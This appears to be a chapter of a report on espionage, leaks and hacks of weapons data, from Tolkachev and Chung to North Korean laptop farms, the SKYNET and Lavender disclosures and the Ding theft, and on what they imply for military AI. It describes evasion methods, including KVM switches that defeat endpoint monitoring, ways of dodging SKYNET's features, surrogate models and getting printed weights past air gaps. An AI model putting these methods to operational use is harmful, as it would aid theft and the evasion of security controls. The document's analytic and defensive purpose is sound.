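These judgments come from the agency that ran the spy and from the people who received his reports, so they may be generous. In *The Billion Dollar Spy*, David Hoffman also values the material very highly. *America's Soviet Sweetheart* (Murphy, 2015) calls Hoffman's book the definitive account. The reversal of the Air Force's electronics plans is stronger evidence than the praise because it was costly.

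The KGB came close to Tolkachev in April 1983, when security staff asked for a list of everyone with access to information on a fighter's target-recognition system. He had passed that information to the CIA a month earlier. He burned his spy equipment and kept a poison pill ready whenever he was called to his boss's office, but the inquiry did not identify him.

Tolkachev passed secrets for about seven years. Another insider eventually exposed him. The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard in 1983 while preparing him to work on the case in Moscow. Royden has little doubt that Howard betrayed Tolkachev to the KGB, in September 1984 or April 1985. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer, also gave the KGB Tolkachev's name. The Soviet Union executed Tolkachev in 1986.

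Soviet bloc intelligence was buying American radar data in the same period. William Holden Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft, sold company documents to Marian Zacharski, a Polish intelligence officer. Time's *Neighbors, yes. And spies?* says Bell had worked at Hughes for 29 years, and Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (1981) reported that he had money trouble after a divorce and a second marriage. The sales went on for about three years before the FBI arrested both men in 1981. Zacharski went on trial that October, which CrimeReads describes as a rare prosecution of an Eastern European agent in the United States. Newsweek also reported that the Soviets had chosen the secret stealth bomber program as their next big target.

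### What a B-2 engineer still knew

That program produced the B-2, and one of its engineers did sell stealth secrets, though two decades later and mainly to China. Noshir Gowadia worked at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986 and contributed to the bomber's propulsion system and stealth features. According to the Justice Department's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*, he kept doing classified work as a contractor until 1997, when the government ended his clearance. Between July 2003 and June 2005 he made six trips to China to help design an exhaust nozzle that would hide a cruise missile from heat-seeking missiles. China paid him at least $110,000.

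A jury convicted Noshir Gowadia in August 2010. Three of the counts concerned the lock-on range of infrared missiles against the B-2, the distance at which a heat-seeking missile can lock on to the bomber. An air defense commander who knows that distance knows how close an interceptor has to get. The equivalent for a military AI system would be a test result showing at what range and under what conditions a detector begins to miss its targets.

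According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Engineer gets 32 years for military secrets sale*, the defense argued that Gowadia had given China only unclassified information. The jury disagreed with the defense about a presentation evaluating the nozzle and a computer file that predicted the missile's signature with the new nozzle and compared it with the abilities of a US air-to-air missile.

Gowadia came to investigators' notice after he marketed his consulting services aggressively, according to *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*, an account by Air Force OSI, which helped investigate him. The Associated Press (2011) reported that he also tried to sell stealth technology to the Swiss government and to companies in Israel and Germany. A more discreet seller might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

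When he was arrested in October 2005, Gowadia had been away from Northrop for 19 years and without a clearance for eight. He had illegally kept some defense information at home, but much of what China bought was his skill as a designer, which he kept when he left. That skill was still useful because the physics of keeping exhaust cool had not changed since 1986. An engineer who leaves a military AI project can likewise take its algorithmic insights with them, though machine learning methods go out of date faster.

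### The engineer with 300,000 pages at home

Dongfan Chung helped China for longer than anyone else described here. He was a stress analyst, an engineer who calculates the loads a structure can bear, and spent most of his career working on the space shuttle's front fuselage at Rockwell and then Boeing. He had also worked on the F-15 fighter and the B-52 bomber. The trial court's ruling, *U.S. v. Chung*, records that he held a Secret clearance from 1973 to 2002.

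The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Chung* (2011), traces Chung's contacts with China to 1979, when he sent a professor in Harbin some course materials and magazine articles. By 1985 Chinese aviation officials were asking him for specific information, such as methods for calculating how long aircraft and helicopter structures last under repeated stress. He wrote that he had sent 27 manuals, and he specifically listed 24 structure manuals from Rockwell's B-1 bomber division. He told one official that he had only partial data on a helicopter's structure because the Defense Department controlled the rest.

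In 1987 a Chinese official advised Chung to pass information through Chi Mak, an engineer at a US naval contractor, because this was safer than other channels. Shortly before a trip to China in 2002, he downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications from a restricted Boeing database. He used correction fluid on more than a third of them to cover the user name, the date or other details. He downloaded more the next year and spent weeks indexing them.

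In October 2005, agents investigating Chi Mak found Chung's details in Mak's address books, and in June 2006 they found the 1987 letter. They began to search Chung's trash, where he had hidden more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents between the pages of Chinese newspapers. On September 11, 2006, he let them search his house, and they found more than 300,000 pages, most of them in binders in a storage area under the house. The search came 21 years after the first known requests from the aviation officials.

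Nobody knows how much of this reached China. The statute of limitations restricted the charges to events after February 2003, and prosecutors identified only six documents as containing trade secrets, four on a shuttle antenna and two on the Delta IV rocket. They had no direct evidence that Chung had delivered the shuttle specifications, and he said he had collected the papers to write a book. The court inferred his purpose from his letters from the 1980s and his behavior since, and sentenced him to 188 months in prison.

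### Four weeks in a sensor laboratory

Chung's employers had little chance of noticing a binder that left the building. Employers today can see much more because a computer can record each file a person copies. Chenguang Gong joined a research company in Malibu, California, in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for infrared sensors. Some of these sensors detect missile launches from space, and others help aircraft spot and jam heat-seeking missiles. An FBI agent's affidavit in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Chenguang Gong* (2024) describes what happened next.

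As a manager, Gong could open the laboratory's full repository, including design records, test data and plans for future products. On 16 days between March 30 and April 25, he copied more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to a flash drive and two external hard drives. He copied more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job with a direct competitor. The files included design libraries for two readout chips, which collect the signals from an infrared detector and turn them into data a computer can use. Other files came from a paused program on sensors for targets that are hard to see. The company valued these secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars.

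The company reacted to his network activity on April 26. Staff searched his office, found the flash drive, questioned him and dismissed him, less than four weeks after the copying began. The FBI found some of the files on devices at his home on May 8, but not the two hard drives, and nine months later it still had not located them.

The investigators also found that Gong had kept documents from earlier employers, some with ITAR markings. Between about 2014 and 2022, he applied many times to Chinese government "talent programs", which recruit experts living abroad. According to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, a 2020 application included the model number of a sensor made by a defense company where he had worked until 2019. In a 2019 email, he wrote that he "took a risk" by attending the programs while working for an American military company.

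One employer caught Gong in four weeks, but it took about nine years for anyone to connect the earlier applications with his jobs. No public evidence shows that the 2023 files reached China, but the missing drives make it hard to rule out. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months in prison in November 2025.

### Leakers and hoarders

Some insiders take secrets without working for a foreign government. A leaker gives them to the press or the public, and a hoarder takes them home and may never show them to anyone.

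Edward Snowden, the source of the slides that list the F-35 data China stole, copied NSA files while working for contractors in 2012 and 2013. The US House intelligence committee later said he took 1.5 million documents, a figure Snowden disputes. The NSA learned of the loss in less than a year because newspapers began publishing the material in June 2013. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began posting classified reports in an online chat group in 2022, many about the war in Ukraine. His superiors saw him taking notes on intelligence that autumn and told him to stop, but he kept his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, a week after the press reported the leak.

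Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took home about 50 terabytes of government material over some 20 years. The FBI found it in August 2016, and he pleaded guilty to keeping defense information. Prosecutors never charged him with giving it to anyone. The NSA thought the whole Byzantine Hades campaign had also taken about 50 terabytes, but both figures are rough, and the amount of data taken is a poor guide to its value.

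| Person | What he took or passed | Start | Discovery | Interval | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | radar documents | late 1970s | 1981 | about 3 years | FBI investigation |
| Tolkachev | hundreds of rolls of film, hundreds of pages of notes | December 1977 | by June 1985 | about 7 years | a former CIA officer |
| Chung | 300,000 pages at home, unknown share passed | by 1985 | 2006 | about 21 years | another spy's address book |
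| Gowadia | stealth know-how, lock-on ranges | by July 2003 | by October 2005 | 2 years or more | his own marketing |
| Gong, last employer | 3,600 files | March 2023 | April 2023 | under 4 weeks | network activity |
| Gong, earlier employers | design files, product details | by 2014 | 2023 | about 9 years | the search after his last theft |
| Snowden | up to 1.5 million documents | 2012 | June 2013 | under a year | publication |
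| Martin | about 50 terabytes | about 1996 | August 2016 | about 20 years | FBI investigation |
| Teixeira | classified intelligence reports | 2022 | April 2023 | about a year | publication |

An owner learns of a published leak at about the same time as the enemy and can start repairs at once. A spy's customer has strong reason to keep the theft secret, so the owner may go on trusting a compromised system for years. If an insider hoarded the material, the owner has to work out whether anyone else ever found it. In these few cases, the employer's own technical monitoring caught a thief only once.

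### How long known spies lasted

Famous cases are a poor sample because the longest and strangest ones attract the most attention. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a study for a US Defense Department research center, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related crimes and whose cases became public. It groups them by the year they began. The last three columns below leave out people whom investigators stopped before they could pass anything, because they never had a career as spies.

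| Began spying | People | Contractors | Stopped before passing anything | Active under 1 year | Active 1 to 5 years | Active 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 12% | 9% | 23% | 37% | 40% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 11% | 39% | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 21% | 28% | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| All | 209 | 14% | 26% | 25% | 39% | 36% |

A typical spy who passed something was thus active for one to five years, and more than a third lasted five years or longer. Tolkachev's seven years would not have been unusual in this group, and Chung's two decades would have been rare but not unique. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, reported to Cuba for 17 years.

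The share of people in each group who were active for at least five years fell from 37% to 26% and then to 18%, a decline Herbig calls heartening. However, much of the first drop came from the many young servicemen of the 1980s who tried to sell secrets and failed. Among those who succeeded, the share with long careers did not fall until the last group.

Part of that later fall may come from the way the cases were counted. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone who started in 1995 and was still undetected in 2015 is missing from the count. Suppose, as a simple model, that new spies start at a steady rate for 25 years and investigators catch each of them at a constant rate of about 10% a year. The true average career is then ten years. But the spies caught by the end of the period will have an average career of only about five and a half years, and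 more than a third of all the spies will still be at work. The model is too simple to correct the real figures, but it shows that counting only caught spies can make careers look much shorter than they are.

The study also measures how long people spied, which can be shorter than the time it took for anyone to find out. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes for Cuba, became an agent in 1983, and the public learned of her case only in 2013. Herbig accepts that other cases remain secret or undiscovered. Her figures cover all kinds of secrets, not just weapons designs, and leave out foreign citizens such as Su Bin.

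Contractors made up 21% of the most recent group, about twice their earlier share. This matters for military AI because contractors do so much of the work. Herbig thinks the rise probably reflects the large number of contractors the government hired after the September 2001 attacks. It doesn't show that contractors are more likely to spy, because the figures aren't adjusted for how many contractors had access in each period.

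Another 43% of the recent group had no security clearance when they began. Across the whole period, 62 people began without one. Of these, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access, and ten relied on their memory of classified information from earlier jobs. A clearance system does not screen very well for either accomplices or remembered information. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) extends the period to 2019 and argues that the benefits of measures against spies should exceed their costs.

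### What insiders can reach that intruders cannot

The U.S. Department of Justice noted that the C-17 manuals that intruders took carried a Pentagon notice against public release, but the charges did not involve classified files. Insiders took more sensitive material. Tolkachev photographed top secret paper documents that were not on any network, Gowadia disclosed classified performance figures, and Snowden and Teixeira took material from classified systems.

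An **air gap**, the separation of a computer from any outside network, stops a hacker in another country, or at least forces him to find someone who can carry a device across the gap. Insiders can still steal data, but the air gap and searches at the door limit what they can carry out. Very large collections of battlefield video are therefore hard for insiders to steal. Half a million hours of Ukrainian footage would take up at least nine times as much storage as everything Martin took, while Ukraine's 5 million labeled frames would take up no more than a tenth as much.

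Weights are even easier to take. A flash drive holds thousands of copies of a small drone detector. Even without a working USB port, an insider could print its 3 million weights as plain characters on about 4,000 pages, fewer than Tolkachev photographed for a single meeting. A large detector with 70 million weights would fill more than 90,000 pages, too many to carry out unnoticed at once. Removing ports and searching bags therefore protects large models much better than small ones, and the models on cheap drones tend to be small.

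Insiders also know what their files mean. The C-17 hacker had to ask Su Bin which files mattered. Tolkachev worked on the systems himself, so he could choose the documents, add notes to explain them and answer the CIA's follow-up questions. An insider on an AI project could explain which test failures the developers had fixed, which they had accepted, and why they had left certain images out of the training data, even if some of this was never written down.

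Many insiders still have access to only part of a program. Chung could not get the helicopter data that the Defense Department controlled, and Tolkachev needed written permission to borrow documents from other institutes, which left a record in his name. Programs can limit the loss from any one thief by dividing access, so that the person who labels images can't open the weights and the person who trains the model can't copy the test reports. This also limits the damage from people hired under false identities, such as North Korean remote workers. But engineers often need to see the whole system to fix it, and managers may find the divisions a nuisance. Gong had access to his laboratory's entire repository and began copying it two months after he started work.

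## Has data about military AI already been stolen or leaked?

Thieves and leakers have also exposed data connected with military AI, though few cases are public and reports are often vague about which files were involved. The known cases include a theft from a maker of AI-powered defense equipment, a large theft of sensor data, and two detailed disclosures of how a system identifies people as suspected militants. In none of these cases is a thief known to have taken a military model's weights from its owner.

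### A North Korean worker inside an AI defense firm

On January 9, 2024, a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment hired a remote software engineer who had sent it a driver's license and Social Security card forged with a real American's details. According to a June 2025 indictment (Justice Department, 2025), he was part of a scheme that placed North Korean workers in US companies to earn money for the North Korean government. The scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024, used the identities of more than 80 Americans and reached more than 100 companies.

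The scheme relied on "laptop farms". A US company usually mails a remote employee a laptop and can see roughly where it connects to the internet, so the laptop had to stay in the United States while the worker was in China or North Korea. *United States of America v. Kejia Wang*, the Justice Department's charging document, describes the steps. The group used paid background-check services to look up Americans whose identities it could use. It forged documents that combined their details with the workers' photographs, wrote résumés for specific job advertisements, including some from cleared defense contractors, and asked the new employer to send the laptop to an American accomplice.

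The accomplice turned the laptop on, signed in with the worker's password and installed remote desktop software so the worker could control it from another computer. Some accomplices instead used a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) switch, a small device that sends the laptop's screen over the internet and passes back the worker's typing. The laptop detects only an ordinary monitor and keyboard, so a company searching for unauthorized programs may find nothing.

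Jason's laptop reached the New Jersey home of Kejia Wang, who managed the American side, three days before the job began. On January 19 a second host, Zhenxing Wang, installed two remote desktop programs on it. Between that day and April 2, someone overseas used the laptop to download files from the firm's servers, some of which carried ITAR markings. The firm hired two more software engineers who were using stolen identities, on January 25 and February 21. Kejia Wang initially told the third engineer's host not to install remote access software, and later told the host to connect a KVM switch.

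The firm fired the third engineer on April 3 and stopped paying the other two at about the same time, so detection took at most about eleven weeks from the first download. That is quick compared with older insider cases, but the worker had reached controlled files after only ten days in the job. The firm had paid the three about $77,000 in wages and lost another $106,200 on network repairs, legal fees and other costs.

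ITAR protects files only if a company knows who its employees are. The firm had the usual documents, but they were fake. According to the indictment, the second engineer told the firm he lived in Georgia but signed a form that gave California as his home. That mismatch might have raised questions, though it could be a drafting error by the prosecutors.

Prosecutors wrote that many of the stolen files concerned sensitive US military technology. They did not name the firm or give the number, size, age or subject of the files. The Justice Department's 2025 announcement mentioned source code among the things workers could reach across the whole scheme, but for this firm it specified only "technical data and other information". The files might have described a trained model or been drawings of a camera mount. The Justice Department's *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North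 Korean Government* (2025) calls the firm a cleared defense contractor, which means the government had approved it for classified work. Nobody has alleged that the workers took classified material.

Little is known about what the files contained, partly because prosecutors did not charge an export offense under ITAR, which would have required them to prove it. They charged fraud, money laundering, identity theft, damage to computers and sanctions violations instead. In Su Bin's case, prosecutors had to put a value on particular documents, which is why the public knows about the F-35 test plan and the C-17 manuals.

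It is also unclear whether anyone in North Korea's weapons programs ever saw the files. The scheme's main purpose was to earn wages, and a worker who wanted to keep a well-paid job had reason not to steal. Still, North Korea has a use for such data. In March 2025 its state media showed Kim Jong Un watching tests of what they called AI-equipped attack drones. No public evidence connects those drones with the California files.

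In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Both had pleaded guilty. The eight other defendants in the indictment, who live abroad, were still at large. One of the American hosts, whom the indictment does not name, was an active-duty member of the US military with a Secret clearance.

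### Sensor data from a Navy contractor

The theft with the clearest connection to training data happened six years earlier, though the published accounts don't mention AI. In January and February 2018, hackers broke into the network of a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which develops submarine technology for the US Navy. Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese government was behind it. HeraldNet's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, which reprints the Post's account, reports that the hackers took 614 gigabytes on a project called Sea Dragon, along with signals and sensor data, information from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018) describes Sea Dragon as a supersonic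 anti-ship missile for submarines.

An electronic warfare library is a catalog of radar and other signals, each matched to the type of ship, aircraft or missile that emits it. A submarine's crew can compare a signal they pick up with the catalog to work out what is nearby. Training a model to do the same job would require almost exactly this material, recorded signals that are correctly labeled. The stolen sensor data may also have been useful for training, depending on whether it was raw recordings or processed results.

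China could benefit from such a signal library without attacking any AI model. Its analysts could look up their own ships, see which signals the US Navy had already recorded, and advise keeping the others unused until wartime. If the Navy later trained a model on the library, the analysts would also know which signals were missing from that training data. The stolen library is best classed as possible training data, because nobody has said publicly whether the Navy used it to train a model.

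The contractor kept all this on an unclassified network. Officials told the Post that the material could count as classified once combined. Battlefield images pose the same problem. A single frame of a tank in a field may be harmless, but an enemy with the whole collection can see which vehicles, seasons and camera angles the model was trained on, and which are missing.

The theft became public on June 8, 2018, at most five months after the first break-in. A Navy spokesman told reporters that contractors must notify the government of a cyber incident, so the company may have reported the breach itself. The stolen data came to 614 gigabytes, about nine times what the C-17 hackers claimed to have taken. Copying that much over a 100-megabit connection would take only about 14 hours.

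Hackers have also tried to get into DELTA, the system that supplies most of Ukraine's training frames. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that someone was sending DELTA users fake security certificates that installed malware, which searched their computers for documents and passwords. The warning did not mention stolen drone footage, and Ukraine had not yet opened its training platform to companies.

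### The SKYNET slides

A thief can learn a lot about avoiding a detection system from a description of it. One of the most detailed public descriptions of such a system comes from the files Edward Snowden took from the NSA. In May 2015 The Intercept published 2012 slides about SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers who carried messages by hand for al-Qaeda.

The NSA started with records of about 55 million phone users. The records showed whom people called, when, and where their phones were, but not what they said. Software computed 80 features for each user. The slides list behaviors such as frequent travel, overnight trips, visits to airports, swapping SIM cards or handsets, switching the phone off often, and using it only to receive calls.

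A **random forest**, which is a collection of decision trees, then gave each user a score. Each tree classifies a user through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the phone was off for more than a certain share of the week. The score is the share of trees that classify the user as a courier. Analysts choose a threshold and look at the people who score above it.

The NSA knew of only seven couriers. It trained the model on six of them and 100,000 randomly chosen users, whom it assumed to be innocent, then tested whether the model could find the seventh. With the threshold set so that the model missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other users. Extra training examples reduced this rate to 0.008%.

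Across 55 million people, a false alarm rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag 99,000, and a rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag 4,400. If 1,000 of those people had really been couriers, the version with the lower rate would have flagged about 500 of them along with the 4,400 others. Statistician Patrick Ball told Ars Technica in 2016 that there were too few known couriers to train and test a model properly, and that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested it on the same records it used for training. One of the highest scores in the slides belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who traveled to meet militants for his reporting.

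The slides revealed most of the model's architecture, including its type and many of its inputs, as well as the size of its training set and its error rates. They did not include the weights, which in a random forest are the questions and cutoffs in each tree, so a courier could not use the slides to calculate his own score.

A courier could still use the list of features. Ordinary caution might lead him to change SIM cards and keep his phone off, but both habits were on the list and could raise his score. If he had read the slides, he would know to keep one phone, leave it on at home and make some ordinary calls. Avoiding travel would be harder because his job requires it, though he could leave the phone behind.

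A hostile state could go further and build a surrogate. It would need phone records for a large population, which a government can often get from its own phone companies, and examples of people behaving like couriers, which its intelligence service could supply. The NSA had only seven examples, so a hostile state could easily have more. The surrogate would not match the original exactly, but it would show which habits mattered most. There is no public evidence that al-Qaeda or anyone else did this, or that couriers changed their behavior after reading the slides.

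The slides date from 2012, Snowden had them by June 2013, and they were public less than two years after that. The NSA may well have replaced the model by then, but it would have been harder to replace the idea behind it, that couriers travel a lot and use their phones in unusual ways.

### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, reported on an Israeli military system called Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that it scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike.

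The officers also said the system started from people Israel already knew to be members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, found the features they shared, and looked for those features in everyone else. One source said the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The model could therefore have learned to score other government workers highly. Officers checked a sample of several hundred results by hand and found about 90% were correct, which the army accepted as good enough.

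Much of what is known about Lavender's features came from a book, not a leak. In 2021 the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, published *The Human-Machine Team* under the initials Y.S. It describes a machine that would find militants using hundreds or thousands of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing addresses often. He did not write that the machine was Lavender. In a 2023 lecture, another Unit 8200 officer explained how to find the unknown members of a group when only some are known. Human Rights Watch later identified this method, positive-unlabeled learning, as the one Lavender uses.

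The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants, and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. The accounts come from people with direct experience, but they spoke anonymously, and the design details, unlike SKYNET's, can't be checked against a document.

If the accounts are accurate, they exposed part of the architecture (the general method, a few inputs and the form of the output) and some details of how the army chose the training examples. A militant could respond by leaving a WhatsApp group or keeping the same phone, but he couldn't remove the records Israel already had and wouldn't know how much any one feature counted. The war also made some of the features less useful, because it forced most of Gaza's people from their homes, and frequent changes of address no longer distinguished militants from anyone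 else.

Both disclosures concern systems that score people from records, and evading them means changing behavior over weeks or months. A target-recognition model classifies a vehicle as it appears at one moment, so a crew that knew the model's weak points could evade it with a new paint pattern or a net.

### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 someone on a hacking forum claimed to have stolen about a terabyte of data from Naval Group, which builds France's submarines and frigates. The data supposedly included source code for the ships' combat management systems, which combine information from radar, sonar and other sensors and help the crew assign weapons to targets. The poster released a sample and gave the company 72 hours to get in touch. Naval Group said it had found no intrusion into its networks, called the affair an attack on its reputation, and filed a legal complaint.

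An outsider can't easily tell a recent theft from a collection of old files or material copied at a supplier. Even genuine code would not necessarily include AI, because combat management systems have long relied on hand-written rules, and there was no mention of a trained model in the public claim. The case is therefore not a confirmed exposure of military AI. It would matter more if the code included the software that feeds sensor data to a model, since an attacker who wants to fool the model needs to know how that software crops, scales or filters its inputs.

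Russia has allegedly tried a more direct method, using an agent to spy on a US defense company's employees. On November 17, 2026, a federal grand jury indicted a Russian man, Igor D'iu, for acting as an agent of Moscow, according to Quinn (2026), *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*. The charges do not name the company, which supplied weapons to Ukraine. The Associated Press' *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026) describes allegations that D'iu's handlers told him on the messaging app Telegram to sit in a coffee shop near the company's office, identify employees and photograph their laptop screens. When the FBI searched his home, agents found a notebook with employees' addresses and detailed profiles of them and their careers.

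Miller (2026) reported in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* that the handlers also told D'iu to place his laptop at chosen spots near the company so that they could try to get into its network remotely. In September, D'iu allegedly followed an employee's car for nearly 30 miles, until she called the police. Agents arrested him on October 30.

No one has said that D'iu obtained any design files, and the case has not gone to trial. If the allegations are true, the most useful thing he collected was probably the notebook, since Su Bin's thefts also relied on a list of names and positions. Photographs of screens could also capture algorithmic insights, though an engineer in a coffee shop may well have only routine e-mail on screen.

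The third case concerns technology for training AI. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account. The pages covered the designs of Google's AI chips and servers, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train large models. While still at Google, he founded a company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

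Ding's method shows how a company with good monitoring can miss a theft. According to the original 2024 indictment, he pasted material from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google found the uploads only after it learned, in late December 2023, that he had presented himself as the chief executive of his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. By then, the first upload was about 19 months old.

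In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of trade secret theft. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that he meant or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge let the trade secret verdict stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

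Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced in September to 12 months less a day and must pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

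The August ruling concerned what Ding intended, but a defender cares about where the files went. A court can rule that espionage was not proven even if a foreign military later reads the files. No public evidence shows that one did. The secrets were not a military model, and neither the verdict nor the charges mention model weights. They would help a rival train large models more cheaply but would not help anyone fool a particular target-recognition system.

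### Which parts have come out

The table grades each case by which part of a military AI system it exposed. It includes two drones from the war in Ukraine, the Molniya and the Hornet, each captured by the opposing side.

| Case | What outsiders obtained | Part exposed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy contractor, 2018 | signals and sensor data, electronic warfare library | possibly training data | unnamed officials |
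| SKYNET, slides published 2015 | model type, features, training set size, error rates | architecture, and test results | the NSA's own slides |
| DELTA users, 2022 | unknown | none confirmed | official warning about an attempt |
| California AI defense firm, 2024 | ITAR-marked technical data | unknown | indictment, guilty pleas by two accomplices |
| Lavender, 2024 | method, some features, choice of training examples | architecture, in part | unnamed officers, which the army disputes |
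| Google (Ding), 2022–2023 | AI chip designs and training software | none, since the system was not military | jury verdict on trade secrets, under appeal |
| Naval Group, 2025 | supposedly combat-system source code | none confirmed | a hacker's claim, which the company denies |
| Silicon Valley defense firm, 2026 | employees' names, addresses and careers | none known | charges not yet tried |
| Molniya drone, 2026 | terrain images, code listing target types | architecture, in part | Ukrainian investigators |
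| Hornet drone, 2026 | a working onboard computer | weights, if the claim is true | one Russian designer's word |

Only the Hornet case suggests that an enemy obtained model weights, and there the enemy captured the weapon rather than stealing a file. If Kuzyakin's claim is true, his engineers had a working copy of the model that they could query, even if they could not read its weights.

The absence of a clear theft is only weak evidence that weights have stayed safe. Armed forces have flown large numbers of drones with trained detectors for only a few years, and thefts often take longer than that to discover. As a rough illustration, if owners discovered thefts at a constant rate with an average delay of three years, about half of the thefts from late 2024 would still be unknown today. Owners and prosecutors also tend to describe stolen files in broad terms, so the "technical data" from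 California could have included weights without the public learning of it.

Weights have leaked from commercial developers. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both leaks happened after the developer shared the weights with outsiders, which a contractor also does when it delivers a model to several armed forces. AI companies now treat protecting weights as a separate security problem.

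Some military models also start from weights that anyone can download. In 2024 Chinese researchers, several of them from the military's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool built on a version of Meta's LLaMA. They adapted it with about 100,000 military dialogue records, far less text than was used in the original training. An opponent who knows which public model a tool is based on already has a similar model to experiment on, and needs to steal only the changes.

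## How fast does stolen design data become useful to the thief?

How soon stolen data becomes useful depends partly on whether the thief can run it directly or must build something from it, and partly on whether the thief wants to copy the weapon or defeat it. The researchers who built ChatBIT had a running model as soon as they had downloaded LLaMA, but someone who downloads an aircraft's drawings still has to build the aircraft.

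Building a copy of a weapon that performs about as well takes factories, materials, machine tools and skills that no document fully records. Defeating the weapon by avoiding, jamming or deceiving it, or by staying out of its range, may take only a few numbers. The United States wanted to defeat Soviet radars, and Tolkachev's documents changed what the US Air Force planned to buy within eleven months of their arrival, though fielding the new equipment must have taken longer. A Chinese air defense planner could have used Gowadia's lock-on ranges the day they arrived.

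An enemy can also defeat a weapon without stealing anything. In March 1999 a Serbian battery shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft with a missile system the Soviet Union designed around 1960. The battery's commander has credited the shootdown to an old long-wave radar and the Americans' habit of flying the same routes. A countermeasure that appears soon after a theft may therefore have been developed without the stolen data.

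### Why drawings are not enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) makes the best-known argument that espionage does not close the gap in complex weapons, and it starts from the number of parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other through heat, vibration or a bad fit. A machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most pairs never interfere, but the builders have to find the ones that do, and drawings of the finished aircraft don't record everything they tried.

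To use stolen design data, a thief needs **absorptive capacity**, meaning the laboratories, test sites, trained workers and past projects that let a country make use of someone else's knowledge. Civilian industry no longer supplies much of it. Carmakers could switch to making aircraft engines in the First World War, but stealth aircraft require such precision that a screw head sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the radar signature. The thief also lacks **tacit knowledge**, which people gain from experience and can't write down. In a large program this knowledge is spread across the whole organization. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could explain only a fraction of it.

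Gilli and Gilli give examples of countries that had the information and still struggled. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Recovering it took ten years and more than $90 million. Japan worked closely with the United States on its F-2 fighter, but the aircraft was no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

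In the propeller case, lack of equipment delayed the Soviet copy but did not prevent it. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable milling machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan and the controls for them from Kongsberg in Norway, in breach of Western export rules.

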